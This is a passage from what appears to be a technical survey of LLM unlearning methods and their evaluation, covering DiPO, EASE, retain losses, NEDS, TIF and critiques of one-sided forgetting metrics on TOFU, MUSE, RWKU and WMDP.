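$$\sum_t\sum_v\big(\pi_w(v)-\pi_l(v)\big)\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

For a fixed pair, the push on each token's logit is therefore proportional to $\pi_w(v)-\pi_l(v)$, whatever the model's current distribution. In the Tolvik example, we can realistically assume that all three genres are among the largest logits, because 5 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 1,600 tokens. With $\alpha=0.5$, the preferred distribution gives "historical" a probability of 0.68 and the rejected one gives it 0.97. The loss keeps lowering the model's probability for "historical" past 0.68, and then past the retrained level of 0.20. The sigmoid weakens the push as training proceeds, much as NPO's weight does. If the pair is instead rebuilt from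 the current model, the target moves with the model.

DiPO nevertheless outscored NPO with a retain loss on TOFU's 10 per cent task, with forget quality of 0.86 against 0.45 and utility of 0.57 against 0.55. As in the original NPO experiments, these scores come from each method's best epoch. But DiPO's forget quality stayed near its peak through the second half of training, so the choice of epoch mattered less than for methods whose forget quality peaks and then declines.

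This stability depends on the retain loss. Replacing DiPO's retain loss with the ordinary one reduced forget quality on the same task to 0.00003, so the preferred distribution in the forget loss doesn't set the right level of forgetting by itself.

On MUSE News, DiPO scored 31.7 on VerbMem and 53.2 on KnowMem for the forget set, well above the retrained model's 20.8 and 33.1. Its PrivLeak was +98.1, which indicates over-forgetting. It preserved retained knowledge, scoring 51.5 against the retrained model's 53.8.

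### Subtracting what the forget set added

Cong and colleagues propose estimating the change that retraining would make, answer by answer. If $p_D$ is the initial model's distribution and $p_R$ the retrained model's, the ideal correction for an answer $y$ is

$$\Delta(y)=\log p_D(y)-\log p_R(y)$$

Subtracting the correction from the initial model's log-probabilities gives the retrained model's predictions exactly. For Tolvik, the correction is 1.50 for "historical", −2.12 for "romance" and −2.01 for "crime". Subtracting it lowers "historical" and raises the other two by definite amounts, which a loss that only suppresses can't do.

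They call this view predictive posterior correction and present it as a way out of a dilemma. If a method suppresses only the wording "historical fiction", the model can still say that Tolvik writes novels set in the past. If it suppresses every answer with that meaning, it also removes guesses that the retained data would support.

The correction contains $p_R$, so it has to be estimated. Their method, EASE, trains two small assistant models, each made from some of the initial model's layers with a small set of trainable weights added. It first picks out the retain examples closest in meaning to the forget set. The *deletion assistant* learns the forget set and these neighbours. The *compensation assistant* learns only the neighbours. Both learn to make uniform predictions on the remaining retain data, and the compensation assistant does so on the forget set too. Each minimizes

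$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{fit}}\big[-\log a(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{uniform}}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(a(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,U\big)\Big]$$

where $a$ is the assistant and $U$ the uniform distribution. When the model generates text, EASE combines the logits of all three:

$$z_{\text{EASE}}=z_{\text{initial}}-\beta^-z_{\text{deletion}}+\beta^+z_{\text{compensation}}$$

The second assistant restores support for related facts that the first would remove. Choosing its examples well is essential. Model utility on TOFU's 5 per cent task was 0.63 with 40 neighbours chosen by meaning and 0.15 with 40 retain examples chosen at random.

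They prove that if the estimated correction is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal one for every answer, apart from a constant shared by all answers, then the KL divergence from the retrained model is at most $2\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't establish that the assistants achieve this accuracy. They are trained without reference to the retrained model, and the developer still has to choose $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$. Even with the perfect correction for Tolvik, EASE would give "historical" a probability of 0.60 at half the right strength and 0.04 at one and a half times the right strength.

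EASE's results are still among the closest to a retrained model's. Cong and colleagues compared each method's distribution of truth ratios with the retrained model's on the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B. The KL divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD (an earlier method that also subtracts an assistant's logits) and 0.268 for SimNPO. The confidence intervals for EASE and ULD overlap. EASE also had the best combined score for forgetting and utility in five of six TOFU settings, although SimNPO had higher forget quality on the 5 per cent task, at 0.99 against EASE's 0.92.

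On MUSE News, EASE scored 32.3 on KnowMem for the forget set, almost the same as the retrained model's 31.7. Its VerbMem score was somewhat too low (13.1, against 20.2 for the retrained model), and its PrivLeak of +31.1 still suggests over-forgetting, though much less than for NPO or SimNPO in the same comparison.

The paper sometimes counts further suppression as progress, despite its own definition of the goal. In one test, each question asked about both a forgotten author and a retained one. EASE's overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.245, which the paper presents as 22 per cent less leakage than ULD's 0.315. The retrained model scored 0.282, so EASE was slightly too low, by about as much as ULD was too high.

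EASE also leaves the initial model's weights unchanged, which is a serious limitation for a deletion request. A company that serves the model through its own software can apply the correction to every answer, but anyone who obtains the weights can leave the assistants out and recover everything.

### What happens when the target is wrong

The Tolvik example shows how far the model would be from the retrained one at each target. The figures assume the model reaches the target exactly, but DiPO's loss would push the model past it, and EGUP's penalty only discourages further forgetting.

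| Target | Probability of "historical" | KL from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| DiPO's preferred distribution, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Ideal correction at half strength | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| As likely as EGUP's proxy answer, "romance" | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Ideal correction | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ideal correction at 1.5 times the strength | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Always "No idea" | 0 | infinite |

A target that is too high causes under-forgetting, but if it lies between the initial and retrained predictions, the model still ends up closer to the retrained one than when it started. A target that is too low can leave the model further away than when it started, as the last row of the table shows. A developer who is unsure which target is right therefore has a reason to err on the high side, unless any remaining recall is unacceptable, as it may be for private data or hazardous knowledge.

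The right level also differs between questions. One of Singh and colleagues' forget questions is how many seconds into its flight the Challenger broke apart. A model that had never read about the disaster would probably not guess 73, so making that answer very unlikely does little harm. Another question is which international agreement influenced Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit. A model that knew nothing of the Cod Wars could still work out the answer, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, from general knowledge of maritime law. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to both, and the test counts both refusals as successful forgetting.

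## How can knowledge close to the forget set be protected?

Unlearning tends to do the most damage to related knowledge, and even a perfect target for the forgotten answers wouldn't determine what happens to that knowledge. Suppose this time that only Maren Tolvik's birthdate must be forgotten. The forget set contains the question "When was Maren Tolvik born?" and the recorded answer "The novelist Maren Tolvik was born on 3 May 1961". Examples in the retain set still call her a novelist, so a retrained model would know her profession, and the unlearned model should too. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses the same case, a profession lost along with a birthdate, to illustrate the damage that NPO often does.

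### A reference model that holds the model in place

The usual protection is a retain loss, and one common version contains a reference model, again a frozen copy of the initial model. For a retained prompt $x$ with answer $y$, it is

$$\ell_r=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

A KL loss on retain examples can use the same frozen copy as NPO to keep the model's predictions from changing. NPO's loss on forget examples keeps falling as the recorded answer becomes less likely than it was under the copy. The KL loss rises as the model's predictions move away from the copy's, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two models agree. Matching the copy is the right target if the retrained model would make the same predictions as the copy on the retain prompts.

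The alternative, ordinary training on the retain examples, pushes up the logit of each recorded token by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, while the KL loss pushes it up by $p_{\text{ref}}-p$. Suppose the initial model gives "novelist" a probability of 0.90 when asked about Tolvik's profession.

| Current probability of "novelist" | Push from ordinary training | Push from the KL loss |
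|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (unchanged) | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.60 (damaged by unlearning) | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 0.97 (higher than before) | +0.03 | −0.07 |

Ordinary training on facts close to the forget set keeps raising the probability of the recorded answer, even when unlearning has not lowered it. The KL loss has no effect while the model's predictions match the reference model's. Once they differ, it moves the probability of every possible token back toward the reference model's, whether that probability has risen or fallen.

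In practice the choice between them seems to matter little. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, tested both with Llama-3-8B on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. The scores are for questions about neighbouring facts, on which the initial model scored 87.6 out of 100.

| Forget loss | No retain loss | Ordinary training | KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
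| NPO | 72.1 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| SimNPO | 77.0 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

With NPO, using either retain loss recovered only about a tenth of what unlearning had removed. Some of SimNPO's gain from ordinary training may reflect weaker unlearning, since the model also answered more of the forget questions (52.0, up from 44.7).

Both losses act only on the prompts they are given. If the retain data consist of encyclopedia articles about rivers, neither loss contains a term for Tolvik's profession, and the model retains that fact only if protecting the articles happens to protect the fact too. *Opt-Out* (2024) raised this concern early on and replaced general text with facts about neighbouring people. For each person to be forgotten, it picked ten others whose Wikipedia pages link to and from that person's page, preferring the most viewed pages.

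*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) tested the effect of such a choice by replacing its neighbour data with general Wikipedia text. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.584 to 0.564 under gradient ascent with ordinary retain training, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL loss. Both drops are in the expected direction, but they are small.

Preserving general ability, by contrast, takes very little retain data. In *RA²* (2026), 25 distinct Wikipedia passages, repeated to fill the same amount of training, preserved MMLU scores about as well as 500 did (56.0 against 56.6). Cutting the method's anchor points from 5,000 to 512 also left MMLU scores nearly unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on a test of knowledge close to the forgotten material from 41.8 to 37.0.

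### Why the damage is local

Xu, Qu and colleagues measured how far each retained RWKU example lay from the forget set in the model's internal representation. They then used ROUGE to compare the model's answers before and after unlearning. The closer an example was to the forget set, the more its answer changed. RWKU has no retrained model, so the measurement can't separate needless damage from changes that retraining would also have caused.

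They cite a theory that does make this separation. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, start with linear regression, where the prediction for an input $x$ is $\theta\cdot x$. Gradient ascent on one deleted example $x_f$ moves the weights along $x_f$ at every step, so it changes the prediction for another input $x_q$ only to the extent that the two overlap. If $e_f$ is the initial error on the deleted example and $\eta$ the step size, the prediction for $x_q$ has shifted after $T$ steps by

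$$\frac{x_q\cdot x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}\Big[(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1\Big]\,e_f$$

The bracketed factor grows exponentially because each step enlarges the error that drives the next one. The factor is 1.59 after ten steps with inputs of length 1 and $\eta=0.05$. If the question about Tolvik's profession has a similarity of 0.8 to the one about her birthdate, its prediction shifts by 1.27 times the initial error. The prediction for a question about a river, with a similarity of 0.1, shifts by 0.16 times that error. Dolgova and Stich prove that, under standard assumptions about random data, the expected excess squared loss over the retrained model is proportional to $(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$, apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Leaving out that term, the expected excess loss is 64 times as large for the profession question as for the river question.

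Their result on retain training shows why it often isn't enough. They analyse logistic regression with more features than examples, trained towards coin-flip labels on the forget set and true labels on the whole retain set. In the limit, the average prediction on every retained example matches the retrained model's, but the prediction on a nearby input outside the retain set can still be wrong. Suppose that input's features are the average of a retained example's and a forgotten example's. If the retrained model gives these two examples logits of 2 and 1, it gives the new input 1.5. Training towards coin flips leaves the retained example's logit at 2 but sets the forgotten example's to 0, so the unlearned model gives the new input a logit of 1. Its probability drops from 0.82 to 0.73.

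The experiments use image classifiers, so the evidence for language models is less direct. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and retrained a model for comparison.

| Accuracy, per cent | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained images | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| Retained couches | 99.7 | 66.6 | 97.4 |
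| New couches | 49.6 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| Forgotten couches | 47.4 | 68.6 | 53.4 |

After gradient ascent, average accuracy on the retained images looks almost perfect, but the model no longer recognizes a third of the couches it should have kept. It also still recognizes too many of the couches it was supposed to forget.

The last column shows the results of their remedy. They train a small classifier on the retained images most similar to the forget set and use its predictions as targets for the forgotten images. When they trained the classifier on random retained images instead, accuracy on the forgotten couches fell to 20 per cent, far below the retrained model's level. So a better target for the forgotten images also protects knowledge close to them.

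### Constraining the neighbouring facts

A developer can also name the facts to protect. GONE is a benchmark built from knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize), so the links show which facts are related. Dahal and colleagues' method, Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS), collects facts near the forgotten one in the graph and keeps the ten closest in meaning. It then aims to minimize the NPO loss while holding each neighbouring answer $y_n$ near its initial probability:

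$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n\mid x_n)}\right|\le\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the probability of "novelist" could move only between 0.81 and 0.99, so a fall to 0.60 would violate the constraint. Nothing would limit how far the probability of the birthdate could fall.

The actual training loss is looser, adding ordinary training on the ten neighbours to NPO with a fixed overall weight. Dahal and colleagues drop the reference probability and $\epsilon$ because they are constants, but without them the loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is inside the permitted range. It pushes the probability of "novelist" up even when it is already 0.90, and it doesn't guarantee that the probability stays above 0.81.

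In the results on GONE, "forgetting" is one minus the word overlap with the forgotten answers, and "locality" is the word overlap on retained facts.

| | Forgetting, Mistral-7B | Locality, Mistral-7B | Forgetting, Llama-3-8B | Locality, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.253 | 0.653 | 0.074 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

On Mistral, NEDS kept more nearby knowledge than NPO for about the same forgetting. On Llama, NEDS forgot far more and kept far less, so the scores don't show which method would keep more at equal forgetting. The locality questions concern the same person or thing as the forgotten fact, but they leave out the hardest cases because Dahal and colleagues chose only facts whose answers lie more than three links from the forgotten answer.

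RWKU tests neighbouring facts more directly. On this benchmark, NEDS cut the neighbour score from 90.7 to 57.7, while NPO cut it only to 86.7. The retain set for this run came from tests of general ability and did not deliberately include neighbouring facts. NEDS also forgot more than NPO, so the lack of chosen neighbours in the retain set may explain only part of the drop.

It is unclear how much the choice of neighbours contributes. When Dahal and colleagues replaced 80 per cent of the neighbours with random entities, locality was 0.894, against 0.882 with the real neighbours. But the forgetting scores in this test were below 0.1, so the models had forgotten almost nothing and there was little damage to prevent.

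### Sampling the nearest examples more often

Xu, Qu and colleagues keep the whole retain set but train more often on the examples closest to the forget set. They rank the retain examples by distance from the forget set's average internal vector, measured relative to how widely the forget examples spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Each example's sampling weight is then

$$w=1+\beta\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\lceil\alpha|D_r|\rceil}\right)$$

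Suppose there are 1,000 retain examples, with $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=3$. If the question about Tolvik's profession ranks tenth, its weight is 3.7. The example ranked fiftieth gets 2.5, and everything from the hundredth onwards gets 1. The nearest hundred then make up 22 per cent of the retain examples drawn in training, up from 10 per cent. EGUP, by Liu and colleagues, instead adjusts the weights of the forget examples according to their similarity to the retained data.

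The sampling is part of KARU, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes its own answers. On forget questions, KARU rewards words of refusal and penalizes words that carry the forgotten knowledge, and on retain questions it does the reverse. It also flattens the model's predictions where the forgotten knowledge would appear. The table shows what adaptive sampling added on RWKU with two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

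| | Forget questions (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| PPO, uniform sampling | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, adaptive sampling | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, adaptive sampling | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Adaptive sampling recovered about six points with almost no reduction in forgetting, which is good evidence for the idea. But the neighbouring facts remained more than 16 points below their initial level, while MMLU under GRPO barely moved (63.3 before, 63.0 after). *PreUnlearn* (2026) warns that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss collateral damage. To find such losses, *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) starts its search with key words from the forget examples.

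The ranking depends on the distance measure. Xu, Qu and colleagues chose their measure because it best separated forget examples from retain examples, which isn't quite the same as predicting which retain examples unlearning will harm. Sampling also can't protect a fact that the retain set doesn't contain. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) concludes that relying on any single kind of neighbour is a mistake and that a varied set gives a better balance between forgetting and utility.

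### Forgetting only some of the words

In the Tolvik example, some of the damage comes from the forget set itself. The recorded answer contains the word "novelist", so NPO lowers the probability of her profession along with that of her birthdate. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses this with Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), which divides each forget answer into *unwanted words*, here "3 May 1961", and *general words*, here all the others.

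The paper tries two ways of sorting the words. The first gives ChatGPT the question and answer and asks which words are unwanted. The second hides each word in turn and has DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the rest. A correct guess marks the word as general. This takes little compute but is crude, because names are hard to guess. In the paper's example, DistilBERT guesses "Idi" where an author's first name is "Basil", so the name counts as unwanted. The method might well treat "novelist" the same way.

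Restricting NPO to the unwanted words isn't enough. On TOFU's 5 per cent task, NPO without a retain loss cut model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. With the loss restricted to the words ChatGPT had picked, utility still fell by 74 per cent, and the general words became less likely even though no loss targeted them. TIF therefore adds ordinary training on the general words. It also replaces NPO's probabilities with logits. If $\hat y$ is the list of unwanted tokens, $z_i$ the current logit of the $i$-th and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ its logit under the initial model, the forget loss is

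$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_i\big(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\big)\right)$$

NPO can make a token less likely by raising the logits of its competitors, which disturbs the rest of the distribution. This loss, by contrast, acts directly only on the unwanted token's logit. But it approaches zero only as that logit falls without limit, so like NPO it has no stopping point. Lowering every logit by the same amount would also reduce the loss without changing any probabilities.

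On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, TIF's forget quality was above 0.90 for all three sizes of forget set. TIF kept over 85 per cent of utility on the two smaller sets and 70 per cent on the largest. These figures come from the epoch with the best forget quality.

The results on MUSE are weaker. Its forget texts were too long for ChatGPT, so Zhou and colleagues used only DistilBERT. Without a retain loss, TIF scored zero on retained knowledge in both settings, so protecting the general words couldn't replace retain data. The table gives each method's KnowMem scores with ordinary retain training added.

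| | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO | TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, forget set | 31.7 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| News, retain set | 55.3 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 43.7 |
| Books, forget set | 30.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Books, retain set | 69.0 | 10.6 | 52.7 | 42.1 |

TIF forgot too little on News and too much on Books, and SimNPO kept more retained knowledge on both. Among the methods with a retain loss, TIF had the PrivLeak closest to zero on News, at −6.1. Sorting the words helps with damage the forget loss would do directly. It directly protects Tolvik's profession because the answer happens to mention it, but not her nationality, which the answer omits.

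### What is possible without retain data?

Some methods, such as CALIBURN, can run without retain data, which a developer may no longer have. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no such method can always match retraining unless the model has stored enough about its training data.

Their definition is strict. Let $A$ be the training algorithm and $\bar A$ an unlearning algorithm that receives only the trained model and the forget set $U$. For every training set $S$ and every permitted $U$, they require

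$$d_\alpha\Big(\bar A\big(A(S),U\big),\ \bar A\big(A(S\setminus U),\varnothing\big)\Big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $d_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence, taken in whichever direction is larger. The second model is the retrained one after the unlearning algorithm has been run on it with nothing to delete, so any noise the algorithm adds affects both models. An algorithm that always returned the same useless model would pass this test, so they also require the algorithm to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

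The obstacle appears in a simple classifier that answers "yes" to every number at or above a threshold, which is set at the smallest "yes" example in its data. Suppose one dataset has "yes" examples at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 90. Both produce a threshold of 3. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining raises the threshold to 4 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. The unlearning algorithm receives the same model and deletion request in both cases, so it can't match retraining in both.

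For $N$ datasets that collide in this way, Radić and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{N-1}{N}-\log u,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

where $u$ bounds the chance that, with nothing to delete, the algorithm moves a model by more than a chosen distance, which must be less than half the gap between the retrained models. With $N=2$ and $\alpha=2$, $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.2 if $u$ is 0.01, and at least 12.4 if $u$ is one in a million. The more reliably the algorithm leaves models alone when it should, the further it must be from retraining in the worst case.

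Similarly, suppose the deletion request covers a biography of Tolvik, and one of two versions of the training set also contains a newspaper profile with the same birthdate. A model retrained on that version without the biography would still produce the date. If the initial models trained on the two versions are indistinguishable, a method that uses only the model and the biography can't determine whether the date should be removed. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such leftover knowledge as a failure of unlearning even when it survives retraining from scratch, but it is correct behaviour if the standard is a retrained model.

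The solution is for the model to store more information. In one construction for the threshold classifier, with 1,024 possible positions for every example in the dataset, the threshold carries 10 bits of information about the data. To support exact deletion of up to 100 examples, the model would need at least 1,000 bits. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, Radić and colleagues construct data whose labels cancel out, so that every fitted coefficient is zero and the model carries no information about which such dataset it was trained on. Exact deletion of single examples would still require about one stored bit for every five examples.

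None of this contradicts the benchmark results of NPO, or of FLAT, a method that uses neither retain data nor a reference model. Radić and colleagues point out that these methods have weaker, task-level goals, such as making the model stop giving certain answers. The theorem concerns a guarantee for every dataset and every request, and a method can do well on many requests without such a guarantee. The theorem still applies to NPO despite its reference model, because that model is a copy of the initial model and adds no information. Large language models memorize much of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use what is memorized.

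## How is over-forgetting measured, and which improvements hold up?

A method can stop a model from giving the recorded answers and still leave it far from the retrained model. A *one-sided* score doesn't detect this, because it improves as recall of the forget set falls, down to zero. A *two-sided* score measures the distance from the retrained model, so it gets worse whether the model forgets too little or too much. Many published improvements were measured with one-sided scores, and several of them shrink or disappear on two-sided ones.

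### Zero recall is not the goal

The two kinds of score can rank methods in opposite orders. The table gives Fan and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU's 5 per cent task. The first two columns cover the forgotten answers, and the entries for the unlearned models are again read as plain scores.

| | ROUGE | Probability | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
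| Retrained | 0.39 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | $4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 |
| IDK training | 0.02 | 0.60 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

If lower ROUGE is better, gradient ascent and GradDiff do best and SimNPO does worst. On forget quality, SimNPO ranks first and gradient ascent fails completely. IDK training also does well on ROUGE because a refusal shares hardly any words with the recorded answer, but the model still gives the recorded answers an average probability of 0.60.

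Averages can also mislead. Fan and colleagues report an average truth ratio of 0.66 for gradient ascent, the same as for the retrained model. Gradient ascent's forget quality is still low because the metric compares whole distributions of truth ratios, and the share of questions below a given ratio differs by up to 32 percentage points between the two models.

According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers run TOFU without the retrained model and judge forgetting only by whether the model fails to reproduce the answers. Used this way, the benchmark can detect too little forgetting but not too much. RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, has no retrained model, so in their view it measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

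When a retrained model exists, subtracting its score makes a one-sided score two-sided. The next table shows these differences for Fan and colleagues' results on MUSE News. PrivLeak is already relative to the retrained model.

| | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | +37.5 | +29.6 | −98.7 | +0.5 |
| Gradient ascent | −20.8 | −33.3 | +20.1 | −53.8 |
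| GradDiff | −15.9 | −2.0 | +108.1 | −25.6 |
| NPO | −18.2 | +23.6 | +108.9 | −16.2 |
| SimNPO | −18.4 | +11.5 | +72.9 | −14.1 |

SimNPO's advantage over NPO partly holds up. SimNPO halves the excess knowledge of the articles' content and brings PrivLeak closer to zero, but it suppresses verbatim recall as far below the retrained model's level as NPO does. GradDiff comes closest to the retrained model on knowledge of the forget set, but it loses almost half of the knowledge it should have kept.

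### What a p-value hides

Forget quality is two-sided, so it can register both under-forgetting and over-forgetting. But it is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as the gap between the distributions. The same gap can therefore give different scores on TOFU's three tasks, which have 40, 200 and 400 forget questions.

In Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, GradDiff has a forget quality of 0.27 on the smallest task, which passes the customary threshold of 0.05. NPO with a retain loss has 0.00008 on the middle task, which fails. Yet both values correspond to the same maximum gap between the distributions.

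| Forget questions | Maximum gap | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.225 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.225 | 0.00008 |
| 400 | 0.225 | $3\times10^{-9}$ |

A high value on the smallest task is therefore weak evidence of success. With Phi-1.5, even plain gradient ascent scored 0.99 on that task. Papers could avoid the problem by reporting the gap itself, which means the same thing on every task.

The threshold also varies between papers. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) requires a p-value above 0.1. In its comparison on the 10 per cent task, NPO had a p-value of 0.059 with the Mixtral model, which passes the usual threshold but fails this one. Unlearning also badly damaged the model, reducing its utility from 0.59 to 0.19.

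Their main experiment shows that the result can also depend on the language of the questions. They used a version of TOFU translated into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin script. Bilingual reviewers accepted at least 93 per cent of the sampled translations in every version. After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model passed the forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages.

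Lizzo and Heck take such failures as evidence that the information is still accessible through another language. They may be right, but the p-value can't establish this, because a model that had over-forgotten in Hindi would fail the same test. Utility was also generally lower in Hindi and Chinese script than in the romanized versions, so damage to the model is another possible cause. Reporting whether the truth ratios were too low or too high would help separate these explanations. The study used only one unlearning method, which directly removes part of the model's weights, so the pattern may differ for NPO and related methods.

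### Can an outsider detect the forget set?

PrivLeak compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's. Solving its formula for the unlearned model gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}=\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}\left(1+\frac{\text{PrivLeak}}{100}\right)$$

An AUC can't exceed 1, so NPO's score of 108.9 on News is possible only if the retrained model's AUC is at most 0.479. If it is 0.47, the initial model's AUC is 0.006, SimNPO's is 0.81 and NPO's is 0.98. Someone shown one forget text and one unseen text could then identify the forget text 81 per cent of the time by choosing the one to which the SimNPO model assigns lower probability. The same method would work 98 per cent of the time with the NPO model. With the initial model, choosing the text with higher probability would work more than 99 per cent of the time. Both unlearning methods would thus reverse the signal that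 identifies forget texts, but NPO would leave it almost as strong as before, while SimNPO would weaken it without removing it.

In the MUSE News table, the model with the PrivLeak closest to zero is one that gradient ascent left unusable. If a model assigns about equally low probability to all text, forget texts no longer stand out, so a PrivLeak near zero is a good result only if the model still works. On Books, Fan and colleagues report SimNPO's PrivLeak as −31.17 in the text and −19.82 in a table. Both negative values indicate under-forgetting, even though the same model scored zero on verbatim recall and on questions about the novels.

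Many papers report raw AUCs without comparing them with a retrained model's. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* shows how misleading this can be. The paper averages five membership tests, oriented so that an AUC near 1 means the forget examples look familiar. Its remedy, Margin Calibration, lowered the average for 13 of the 14 methods. But an AUC of 0.1 is as informative to an attacker as one of 0.9, who only has to reverse the guess. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* therefore also reports the distance from chance, averaged over the tests:

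$$\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|\text{AUC}_i-0.5\right|$$

The distance from chance improved for only 6 of the 14 methods, and its mean barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. NPO's average AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.17, ending further from chance than it began. RMU was the only method whose average AUC rose, from 0.39 to 0.47, which is a loss on the raw score but a move towards chance. On MUSE News, calibration raised the distance from chance from 0.028 to 0.228.

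The before and after AUCs on TOFU come from different evaluation programs, so small differences between them mean little. Chance (0.5) also isn't quite the right target, since even the retrained model's AUC on News is below 0.48, presumably because the forget articles differ slightly from the unseen ones in ways unrelated to training. PrivLeak accounts for such differences, but computing it requires the retrained model.

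### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so it can at best show whether a model still works, and the usual multiple-choice scores measure this poorly. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and also had the models write free-form answers.

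The methods fall into three families. The first drives the model's predictions away from those of the initial model and includes GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two hardened versions of NPO. The second scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text, as RMU does. The third trains the model to refuse, as DPO and IDK training with answer preservation do.

A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D, so the model can pick an option even if it can no longer write a sentence. When Fan, Wang and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology, models unlearned with NPO and RMU both picked a wrong option, which counts as successful unlearning. When asked to write the answer instead, both models produced nonsense.

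They scored written answers on the forget set with an entailment test, which checks whether an answer is factually consistent with the initial model's. They included sample answers in the prompt to show the model what format to use, so that a badly formatted answer would be less likely to count as forgetting. They measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests, and added GSM8K's maths problems and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

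Models unlearned with NPO and RMU kept similar general ability on multiple-choice tests, but the NPO models did much worse when they had to generate text. The paper analyzes the logits and attributes this gap to NPO collapsing them. It then ranks the families of methods by averaging the two formats and weighing forgetting against general ability. Representation methods rank first, refusal methods second and the NPO family last, and the best method in each is RMU, DPO and SimNPO, respectively. The NPO family generally forgot the most but ranks last because it damaged general ability.

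DPO collapsed on TOFU, but here it scored about the same as the initial model on GSM8K and IFEval. This is probably because maths problems are so unlike questions about pathogens that the refusals didn't spread to them, whereas TOFU's retained questions closely resemble its forgotten ones. The added tests are therefore good at detecting a model that can't write, but they may miss the loss of knowledge close to the forget set.

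Over-forgetting can also make a model look secure. Without special hardening, models trained with the NPO family of methods resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with RMU and similar methods. Fan, Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the NPO models had become worse at writing anything, including the forbidden knowledge. They similarly warn that a heavily quantized model, whose weights are stored with fewer bits, may fail the forget questions only because it has become less capable overall. Tests of forgetting after quantization should therefore also measure general ability.

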